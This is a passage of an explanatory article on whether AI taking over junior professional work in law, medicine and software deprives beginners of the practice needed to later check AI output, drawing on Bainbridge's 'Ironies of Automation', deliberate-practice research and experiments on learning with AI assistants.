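# Loss of beginners' experience when AI does entry-level professional work

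## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

Professions such as law, medicine, accounting and software engineering have long trained newcomers by giving them routine work. Generative AI (software that produces text, code or images) now does a growing share of that work, but these professions still rely on experienced people to check its output. The worry is that today's beginners will miss the practice those people learned from, and that in a decade or more too few people will be able to tell when an AI system is wrong. Lawyers, medical educators, economists and software researchers have each described a version of this problem in recent years. The core idea goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on automated industrial plants by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London.

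### A task with two products

When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers read the contracts the other company has signed, a step called due diligence. Much of this reading traditionally falls to first-year associates, the most junior lawyers in a firm. An associate may search hundreds of agreements for, say, a clause that lets an important customer leave if the company changes hands, and then write up her findings for a senior colleague. The client pays for the write-up, but the work also trains the associate. Roberts and Wilkins (2026) write in *The training crisis*, an essay for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, that she learns what a normal clause looks like, how parties negotiate and where to look for hidden risks, and that ten years later clients trust her judgment because of it. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), Nik Guggenberger, a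 law professor at the University of Houston, similarly says that junior work has always served both billing and training, and that juniors have less and less to train on as machines take it over.

A formative task is routine work that also teaches the beginner who does it. Examples include contract review, a trainee doctor's first attempts at a diagnosis, and a junior programmer's bug fixes. According to *AI Is Changing Law* in Today's General Counsel, AI tools can now summarise a contract in seconds and suggest changes to its wording. The client still gets the write-up, sooner and perhaps more cheaply, and has no reason to complain. But no associate has learned from reading the contracts, and the firm's accounts don't record that loss.

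### The operators of automated plants

Bainbridge wrote about process control, the running of plants such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who thought human operators unreliable and inefficient would automate as much of the job as possible, leaving operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators then had to check that the automatic controls were working and, if they were not, call a more experienced colleague or take over by hand.

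Watching an automated process does not maintain the skill needed to control it by hand. An experienced operator moves the output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced again. Something has probably also gone wrong with the plant when he takes over, and Bainbridge argued that he would then need more skill than average.

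Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply more closely to the professions. To deal with a fault that no manual covers, an operator has to understand how the process behaves and work out a strategy from that. In her account, people acquire such knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and they retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Students retain little of the theory they learn in a classroom without practical exercises, because they have no framework that would give it meaning and have not connected it with the points in the job where they would need it. Former manual operators were still supervising the automated systems of the early 1980s, and Bainbridge reported some concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations of operators to have.

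She made the remark in one sentence and offered no data for it, but it does imply that the early record of an automated system can mislead. As long as the supervisors learned the work by hand, that record shows how well the machine performs alongside veterans, and it is poor evidence of how the machine will perform alongside someone who has only ever watched. Nearly everyone senior enough today to review an AI system's legal drafts or code learned the work before such tools existed.

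Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems effectively. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if a plant used a computer because human judgment was not good enough for certain decisions, the operator had no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training.

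### How a profession differs from a plant

Simkute and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, applied the argument to office work with AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their point as a shift in the worker's job from producing content to evaluating and verifying it. System administrators, who keep an organisation's computers and networks running, are probably the modern workers most like the plant operator. Those who took part in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) described this same shift. One estimated that AI might complete 60 to 70 percent of a task, with the remaining adjustments still requiring expertise.

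Even so, most professional checking differs greatly from handling an emergency in a control room. A lawyer reviewing a contract drafted by AI has a finished document that she can reread, check against other sources, discuss with a colleague and send back. She does not have to keep track of a changing process in her head, as plant operators did. Some of them came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up a picture of the plant's state. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and by that reasoning a law firm should be better placed than a chemical plant. Some medical work is closer to plant operation. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that a clinician may have little opportunity during a time-critical procedure to question the software's reasoning before acting.

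In other respects the profession is worse off. A plant has alarms, even if they sometimes come late, whereas a badly worded clause can go unnoticed in a signed contract for years. Roberts and Wilkins argue that errors also get harder to see as AI improves: a reviewer can easily catch an invented citation but may miss a plausible clause that is slightly wrong. Professional skill is also mostly mental, and research reviewed in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) found that unused skills decay faster in cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than in physical ones.

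The number of people affected also differs. When one operator loses his manual skill, the plant can send him to a simulator or, as Bainbridge proposed, give him a short period of manual control in every shift. If a profession stops giving beginners formative tasks, each year's intake misses them, at many employers at once. The effect would be hard to see for some time, because older colleagues would still be doing the checking. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this stage masking. Managers see plausible AI output and believe they have replaced a human capability, so they hold back on hiring, and the loss of know-how and apprenticeships shows up later. The paper is a synthesis with no new data, so this sequence is a hypothesis. If it is right, some of the people who could have taught the missing skills will have retired before anyone looks for them.

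### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Deskilling is one of three terms medical writers have popularised for the ways reliance on AI can damage skill. It means losing a skill through disuse. An example is a veteran operator who, after years of watching a process run, takes control and makes it oscillate.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start. *AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) describes a student who habitually has AI produce diagnoses and treatment plans before attempting their own. The student may look fluent in any exercise that allows AI but still lack the knowledge needed for licensing examinations and independent patient care.

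Mis-skilling is learning wrong habits or beliefs from faulty machine output. In one of Quinn's examples, a dental student might pick up a racially biased diagnostic association from an AI system and keep applying it when reasoning without it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers that a language model gave to clinical scenarios.

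The origin of the trio is a little unclear. Greengrass credits it to Berzin and Topol's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, published in *The Lancet* in October 2025. But Abdulnour and colleagues had already listed all three terms in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August, citing earlier work.

A deskilled doctor and a never-skilled one can get the same result on a single test of unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task without AI. Greengrass predicts that they would respond differently to retraining. Memory research has found that people relearn apparently forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so the doctor who once had the skill should regain it sooner. Nobody has tested this in clinicians who use AI. If the prediction holds, veterans need less training to regain a skill than beginners need to learn it, which is a reason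 to worry more about beginners.

However, seniority only partly protects against mis-skilling, which can happen at any point in a career. An experienced doctor is still a novice when treating an unfamiliar condition, and Greengrass suspects that clinicians will rely on AI most in those cases, though this too is untested.

### The argument in five premises

The worry amounts to an argument with five premises:

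1. Routine work builds judgment in the beginners who do it.
2. Checking AI's output requires that judgment.
3. AI removes the routine work, or removes the learning in it.
4. Nothing replaces the lost practice.
5. Human checkers will still be needed when today's beginners are senior.

If all five premises are true, the professions are heading for a shortage of people who can check the AI they use. The argument fails if any one premise is false, and each may be true in one profession but false in another.

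Lawyers disagree about how much routine work teaches. Wilkins, in the essay with Roberts, doubts that document review was ever good training, since no one has shown that exhausted associates reading files at three in the morning learn efficiently to recognise confidential exchanges between lawyer and client. Bloomberg Government's *Legal mentorship was already broken, AI just made it obvious* likewise treats drafting as a proxy for training, one that hid how fragile the system was. If these critics are right, a junior lawyer who no longer does such work misses less training than people fear.

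People may also be able to learn to check work without spending years doing it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls this skill "verification competence" and counts it as part of the role that remains for people. Bainbridge held that a human monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like, but allowed that special training or displays might supply that knowledge. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) say it is unclear how AI assistance affects the skills needed to supervise AI, and they ran experiments with programmers to study the question.

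Beginners can lose the chance to learn from entry-level work in two ways, which need different kinds of evidence. First, an employer may hand the work to software and hire fewer juniors. Ide (2025) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that a technology which replaces entry-level work and makes experts more valuable can reduce the future supply of those experts, to the extent that it cuts juniors off from the best mentors and firms. Hiring data are relevant here, but researchers dispute how much of the recent weakness in junior hiring is due to AI. Second, juniors may keep their jobs but do the work with AI. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineers, the eight junior participants said they now get good results without the struggle they used to have. The paper says "output without understanding" has replaced that struggle,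 and one junior admitted to not knowing what not to do. These are the impressions of a small group, although the senior participants described the same gap.

The loss may not be general, either. Tiffany Tucker, an assistant dean at the University of Houston Law Center, told Axios that AI may create new legal jobs rather than erase entry-level ones. In medicine, the 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* draws on two studies of students to suggest that AI's effects may depend on the individual and the educational environment.

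Other kinds of practice could fill the gap. Roberts and Wilkins mention simulated negotiations, structured mentoring and exercises that AI sets and marks. They doubt that a rehearsal teaches as much as a live deal with a client's money at stake, and note that pilots fly as co-pilots before they fly alone, however many hours they have spent in a simulator. Bainbridge pointed out that no one can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training for extreme situations had to concentrate on general strategies.

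Human checkers might no longer be needed if AI systems became reliable enough, or checked one another well enough, that human review added nothing. Beginners would still not learn the skill, but much less would depend on it. Bainbridge expected people to stay involved for reasons other than efficiency, such as the public's unwillingness to accept high-risk systems with no human component. Similarly, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* observes that Article 14 does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

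## How does routine work turn a beginner into an expert?

The first premise of the argument is that routine work builds beginners' judgment. Research on skill supports this for some routine work. Much depends on whether beginners have to make decisions and then see the results, and plenty of junior work involves neither.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some professional knowledge can be written down in a manual. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* gives the example of investment banking, where filling in a financial model is largely a standard procedure. Turning the finished model into advice is harder, because the banker has to choose the right model, spot oddities that the standard checks miss and change the method when something unforeseen happens. These abilities depend on tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people cannot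 fully put into words.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that an art nobody can specify in detail can be passed on only by example, from master to apprentice. In a passage Ide quotes, he wrote that by watching and imitating the master, "the apprentice unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules the master does not know he follows.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers then used structured interviews about specific past cases to identify a set of cues. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

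The nurses had learned the cues by looking after many sick infants, which fits Polanyi's account. But the researchers then confirmed the cues at a second hospital and built a training programme for new nurses around them. So knowledge can be tacit only because nobody has yet put it into words, and once someone does, a beginner might learn part of it without years on the ward. Kahneman and Klein note that the programme spread widely, but they give no results for how well nurses learned from it.

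Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, who studied apprenticeship in the early 1990s, emphasized the group more than the single master. In their account, newcomers start at the edge of a working group, doing small but real jobs in which mistakes do little harm, and move towards the central work as they learn how the group operates. On this view, a junior lawyer's small jobs give her a reason to be in the room, where she learns partly from the contracts and partly from hearing her seniors argue about them.

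There is some evidence that beginners learn more when they work near experienced colleagues. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues, who used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a Fortune 500 firm to compare software engineers who worked near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code, and other employers were more likely to hire them away. This is good evidence, but it does not separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the tasks the engineers were doing.

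### When experience produces judgment

Many people spend decades in a job without developing good judgment about it. Daniel Kahneman studied the errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions under time pressure. They expected to disagree when they compared their findings, but they mostly agreed. Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up information from memory, and that information supplies the answer.

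Kahneman and Klein concluded that people develop trustworthy intuition only if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough that valid cues exist. In their terms it has high validity, meaning a stable relationship between cues that someone could in principle identify and what happens next.
- The person has an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

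Firefighting meets the first condition, since a building about to collapse very likely gives early signs. Predicting the price of a single share does not, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. A stock picker can therefore practise for thirty years, see the result of every pick, and learn very little. Some environments are worse because the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands in between, so he infected patients whose illness then seemed to confirm his hunches.

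People in a profession can be expert at some of its tasks and not at others. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which occupations develop real expertise. He listed accountants, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts among those that do, and stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts among those that do not. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An auditor, for example, may be skilled with hard data such as the money customers owe a company, but much less skilled at recognising signs of fraud. Whether junior audit work builds judgment therefore depends on the task. Checking what customers owe might build it without giving the junior any skill in detecting fraud.

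Professionals often can't tell which of their judgments are skilled, because a sound intuition and a baseless one feel the same. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. This makes outside feedback more important for beginners, who have no other way to learn that a confident answer was wrong.

Their conditions apply to fast, intuitive judgment, while a lawyer reviewing a draft has time to reason and look things up. But she first has to notice that a clause is odd, which takes the kind of recognition they describe. They also count more than live work as practice, and suggest that fire commanders learned from years of imagining and discussing fires as well as from real ones.

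### Why effort matters

People tend to remember what they produced themselves better than what they read, which psychologists call the generation effect. In a typical experiment, some participants read a pair of words while others see the first word and have to complete the second. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls a wider set of conditions "desirable difficulties" because they make learning feel slower but improve retention, such as spacing out practice or testing oneself. Much of this research uses word lists and short texts, so it only suggests what might happen to someone learning to read contracts.

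Difficulty alone doesn't make practice effective. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) describes an experiment in which people practised repeating back strings of digits. Their improvement depended less on how much effort they made than on whether they used it to find a better method. One participant only rehearsed the digits and hardly improved. All those who linked the digits to things they already knew improved dramatically, and one who worked out an efficient way of retrieving them raised his performance by more than 1,000 percent.

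Beginners often direct their own effort badly because they cannot hear or see what they are doing wrong. Researchers who filmed children aged seven to nine practising an instrument alone found that the children did not recognise their mistakes. They played the piece through a few times and essentially did not improve. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) cites this as evidence that practice time can be a poor measure of learning. A first-year associate reading her fortieth contract with nobody checking her notes may also miss her mistakes and improve little.

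### The dispute over deliberate practice

The best-known claim about practice, from the 1993 paper by Ericsson and colleagues, is that differences in deliberate practice largely account for differences in how well people eventually perform, even among elite performers. Deliberate practice here means activities designed specifically to improve performance, which a teacher sets and the student carries out between lessons, with full attention, immediate feedback and many repetitions. The researchers asked violinists at a music academy to estimate how much they had practised alone in each year of their lives. By age 20, the best group had accumulated more than 10,000 hours on average, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600.

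Macnamara et al. (2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants to test how strongly accumulated practice correlates with performance. Across all the studies the correlation was 0.35. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in performance between people that practice statistically accounts for, which was about 12 percent. The share was 26 percent in games, 21 percent in music, 18 percent in sports and 4 percent in education. In professions the correlation was 0.05, so practice accounted for about a quarter of one percent, which was not significantly different from zero.

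The figure for professions is weak evidence against the view that junior lawyers need practice, because it rests on only seven results from 321 computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. A rough calculation from the p-value of 0.62 suggests that the true correlation could lie between about −0.15 and 0.25, so practice might account for as much as 6 percent of the variance. Macnamara et al. suggested that the figure may be low because deliberate practice is less well defined in professions, or because some participants started with more expertise than others and needed less practice to reach the same level.

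The design also limits what we can infer about beginners from the figure. Never-skilling concerns the difference between people who have practiced and people who haven't, but these studies compared people who had all done some practice. Macnamara et al. left out experiments that compared a trained group with an untrained one. Among programmers who have all written code for years, a few hundred extra hours may explain little of the difference between them, but someone who had never written code would still be unable to do the job.

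Their finding that practice matters more in predictable activities may be more useful. Practice accounted for 24 percent of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. This fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition and suggests that practice should build judgment faster in the more regular parts of a profession.

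Ericsson and Harwell replied that the meta-analysis had counted hours that were not deliberate practice, including nursing students' time at lectures, athletes' time watching their sport on television and team training that no coach had tailored to the individual. The researchers who studied the referees had themselves said that most of the recorded practice had little to do with making accurate calls. Ericsson and Harwell kept only the 14 of the original 157 results in which performance was reproducibly superior, the practice was meant to improve that same performance, and the person practised alone or under individual supervision. In these, practice accounted for 29 percent of the variance, more than twice the original figure.

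They then raised the estimate from 29 to 61 percent to correct for measurement error, since people misremember their practice hours and measures of performance are also inaccurate. The correction divides the 29 percent by the product of two reliabilities, which they put at 0.6 and 0.8. Both values are judgments drawn from scattered studies, and higher values would make the correction much smaller, so 29 percent is the safer estimate.

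It provides no direct evidence about professions, however, because none of the studies of professions met the three criteria. So the two sides disagree about violinists and chess players, on whom they have data, and neither has good evidence about lawyers, accountants or doctors. People who cite the "less than 1 percent" to show that practice hardly matters at work are relying on a very small sample, while the 10,000 hours cited for the opposite view come from violinists.

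Data from both sides of the debate suggest that a teacher doesn't have to design the practice. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the violin study and found that teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variance in performance than practice alone. In Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis, the correlation between practice and performance was 0.56 with a teacher or coach and 0.51 without one, which was not a statistically significant difference. A profession might therefore not need a formal curriculum to train its beginners, as long as they are trying to improve and can tell whether they have.

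### The case against routine work

Critics of traditional junior work can cite the 1993 paper, which explicitly excluded paid work from deliberate practice. Ericsson and colleagues called the learning opportunities in work "far from optimal". An employee has to perform well now, and mistakes are expensive, so she falls back on methods she trusts. In the paper's baseball example, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, perhaps one or two of them relevant to a particular weakness. In a practice session of the same length with a dedicated pitcher, he could face several hundred.

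People can also do routine work for years and still perform far below what they could achieve. The same paper reports that typesetters with around ten years in the job improved their output by between 58 and 97 percent over 20 weeks once they could earn a bonus for better performance. A study of pianists found that older professionals had accumulated nearly 58,000 hours of solitary practice, against about 18,000 for young experts, but played no better. Much of the extra practice had gone into maintaining skills they already had.

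The survival of a task also does not show that it taught anyone anything. A law firm that bills by the hour earns money from an associate's document review whether or not she learns from it, and Wilkins, as noted earlier, doubts that she learned much. In Ide's model, a novice has no savings and cannot borrow against future earnings, so she can pay an expert for the chance to learn only with her labour. The main version of the model assumes that every routine task gives equal access to the expert's knowledge, but Ide also considers a version in which some tasks teach nothing and serve only as payment. If software took over those tasks, the novice would lose no learning from the work itself, but she might lose her means of paying for a place near the expert.

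This is a strong argument against the value of repeating the same work for years, but a weaker one against the value of a beginner's first months. Ericsson and colleagues noted that new employees often have a period of apprenticeship or supervision before their employer expects reliable performance, and the complaint about entrenched methods applies to the work after that period. In a later handbook chapter, Ericsson wrote that "merely executing proficiently during routine work" may not lead to further improvement, but a beginner is not yet proficient. The firm's routine work is still new to her, and she probably learns most from it before it becomes routine for her too.

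Some evidence also suggests that simply taking part helps. Ericsson and Harwell use the term naïve practice for just doing the activity, which in a profession means carrying out the job as it comes. Eight studies measured both naïve practice and practice aimed at improvement, and their correlations with performance were 0.39 and 0.51 respectively. The 0.39 does not show that taking part improved performance, because people who perform well may also choose to take part more.

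### A test for formative tasks

This research suggests that a task is likely to teach a junior a lot if it meets three conditions. She has to make a decision, not only carry one out, and learn the outcome soon enough to connect it with what she did. She also needs cases similar enough for patterns to recur but different enough that she can't repeat the last answer. Even then, the field must be regular enough to have patterns. Picking shares would meet all three conditions but teach little, because the market is too irregular.

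The questions are inferred from studies of musicians, chess players, nurses and fire crews, so the answers below are estimates of what each task could teach.

| Task | Does the junior decide something? | Does she learn the outcome? | Do the cases vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting slides | Mostly layout | Quickly, when a manager changes it | Very little |
| Reviewing contracts | Whether a clause is normal and whether it matters | Only if a senior goes over her findings; a dispute may take years | Yes across deals, less within one batch |
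| Fixing a small bug | What causes the fault and what to change | Often within minutes, by running the program | Yes |
| Writing up a patient | Which findings matter and what diagnosis they suggest | From a senior's corrections, test results and the patient's progress | Yes, within the range a ward sees |

Of the tasks listed, fixing a small bug gives a beginner the best feedback. She can see whether the program works after the change, and few tasks in law or medicine show a result so quickly. But a fix can pass every test and still make the software harder to maintain. Emanuel and colleagues' result would suggest that she may learn this only if an experienced colleague reads her code.

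Writing up a patient can be good training, but only if the trainee sees the results. She examines the patient, chooses what to record and commits to a likely diagnosis. If she moves to another ward before the results arrive, she may never learn that her diagnosis was wrong, and may go on making the same mistake with more confidence.

Formatting slides fails the test because it involves few decisions and little variety, and the feedback concerns layout. After a year of aligning text boxes, a junior consultant is not much better at judging whether the client's strategy makes sense. But the test may be unfair to this task, because it leaves out what people learn by watching. If a junior is in the room to format the slides when the partner explains why she cut three and reversed the order of the rest, the junior learns by seeing an expert at work, as Polanyi's apprentice did.

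The training value of contract review varies most from one employer to another. An associate learns from the task when her supervising lawyer goes through her findings and tells her which clauses she misjudged. If she sends the same findings to a shared folder and never hears about them again, she gets repetition without feedback, though the client receives the same document either way. Handing contract review to software would therefore deprive juniors of a good deal of training at firms that give feedback, but very little at firms that don't.

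## Do beginners learn less when AI helps them?

Many juniors still do the tasks that build their skills, but now with an AI assistant. Researchers have studied how this affects learning by giving AI to some learners and not others, then testing everyone without it. In several experiments, the learners who had used AI did worse on the test, especially if the AI had given them complete answers. In others, they did as well as the learners who had worked without AI, or better. Most participants were students or programmers who spent between half an hour and a few weeks on the material.

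### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin's experiment bears most closely on the worry about checking AI's work. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program work on several jobs at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. In one task they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the other they retrieved records and handled errors from missing ones.

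All the programmers could read the instructions and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Both groups had up to 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as they could.

The participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding bugs, all skills people need to check code written by AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17 percent difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15 percent. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Because there were so few participants, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, by a rough calculation. The AI group did not finish significantly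 faster. Four people in the group without AI never completed the second task, but that group still scored higher on the quiz.

The gap was widest on the questions about finding bugs, perhaps because AI users ran into fewer errors while they worked. In the screen recordings, the typical AI user ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical programmer without AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so a programmer who fixed them alone had to learn a concept that the quiz tested. One AI user wrote afterwards that they felt they had gotten "lazy" by using the assistant.

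Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
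| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative debugging | Had the AI find or check bugs again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, and the 12 in the other three about 33 percent. But the participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The best group score comes from only two people. Programmers who retyped the AI's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it, so retyping seems not to have helped them learn.

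### How far the result applies to juniors

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complained that people were treating the experiment as proof that AI makes programmers slower and dumber. The AI users were not slower, and most participants were not juniors. Twenty-nine of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. They were beginners at Trio, but they already knew how to read an error message and what to ask. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show whether juniors lose more than veterans.

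The set-up may also have encouraged people to use the assistant carelessly. The platform prompted the AI group to use it, the instructions stressed speed, and everyone received $150 whether or not they learned anything. A programmer who expected to work with Trio for the next year would have more reason to study it. Since the quiz came straight after the tasks, it did not measure how much either group remembered later.

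Goedecke argues that AI users might make up the loss by doing more tasks. If a programmer learns 75 percent as much from each task, she needs to finish a third more tasks in the same time to learn the same amount. This works only if the extra tasks teach her something new. Doing more tasks could not have helped much in this experiment, because the AI group saved no significant time on average. Goedecke replies that many in that group wasted time retyping code, and that the rest were about 25 percent faster than the programmers without AI. But this estimate of the time saved is weak because it drops some participants after the results were known.

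He also questions the choice of GPT-4o, which was already dated. But a better model might not have helped people learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools studies of university students, found no significant difference between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because the coursework rarely needed the newer ones. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which write and run code with little human involvement. They did not test this, but it is plausible because a programmer who encounters fewer errors has fewer to learn from.

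### School mathematics with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) compared practice using two chatbots with practice without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers, and a third without AI. All three groups then took a test without AI.

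KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 percent worse on the test. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), the working-paper version of the study, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and so did worse on their own.

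The tutor prevented the harm, but it did not help students learn more than those without AI, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the students without AI were far behind. Unlike the other chatbot, the tutor both withheld answers and had hints from teachers to draw on, so the trial can't show which of these changes protected the students.

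Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the classroom. For the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), they gave 354 people 15 fraction problems and let about half of them use an AI assistant at first. Participants could get a solution by typing "answer?". Once the AI was removed, the people who had used it solved fewer problems and gave up more easily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares such experiments, puts the loss across all the trials by Liu and colleagues at about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

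Part of this loss may be temporary, since someone who has just lost a convenient tool may stop trying out of annoyance and might do better the next day. But in an experiment by Barcaui (2025), described in the same comparison, the test came much later. Of 120 learners, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later, so annoyance is unlikely to explain every such result.

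### Competitive programmers

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, used practice records from 2018 to 2025 to follow 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and enter contests. Contest results determine each user's rating, which, like a chess rating, measures skill relative to other users.

Codeforces has no record of who uses AI, so Yao looked for patterns in users' submissions that might indicate it. A user who submits AI-written solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into a single score and compared it with the change in each user's rating after ChatGPT's release.

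The result depended on whether the users had also reached the finals of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Contestants in these finals are supervised and have no access to AI. Among the 5,283 users who had not reached them, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6 percent of the average gain of about 300 points across all users. Among the 1,407 finalists, there was no significant relationship.

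Yao also looked at collegiate finalists who had started competitive programming after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, came out in 2021. Those whose habits had moved further in the AI-like direction were on teams that did slightly better in the AI-free final, solving about 0.16 more problems for each standard deviation of change in habits. The average team solved 4.8 problems.

Yao's explanation is that some programmers let AI replace their practice, while others use it to practise harder. Qualifying rounds without AI would remove most of the first type, so finalists with habits that indicate lost practice in ordinary users could instead be practising better. If this is right, an employer cannot tell which type a junior is from her AI-assisted work and needs to see what she does without AI.

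The data fit this account only loosely. The AI-like habits did not jump when ChatGPT appeared. The difference between newer and older users was close to zero on the easiest problems, where AI should have been most useful, and largest on some of the harder ones. The score may therefore partly measure something other than AI use. When Yao included less active users, finalists with higher scores also had smaller rating gains. Finalists may also have had better coaching. AI may have slowed learning among ordinary users and not among the elite, but these records don't show that it affected either group.

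### When people kept or gained skill

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant raised productivity most among novices and less skilled agents. According to Yao's account of the paper, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. This suggests they had learned something from using it.

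These employees were doing their real jobs, so the result is more relevant to workplaces than most of the experiments with students. However, speed is a narrow measure of skill. Support agents also handle many short, similar conversations and usually learn quickly whether the customer's problem is solved, while junior lawyers reviewing contracts often get no such feedback.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some students could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o open on their screens. The others could use only ordinary sources.

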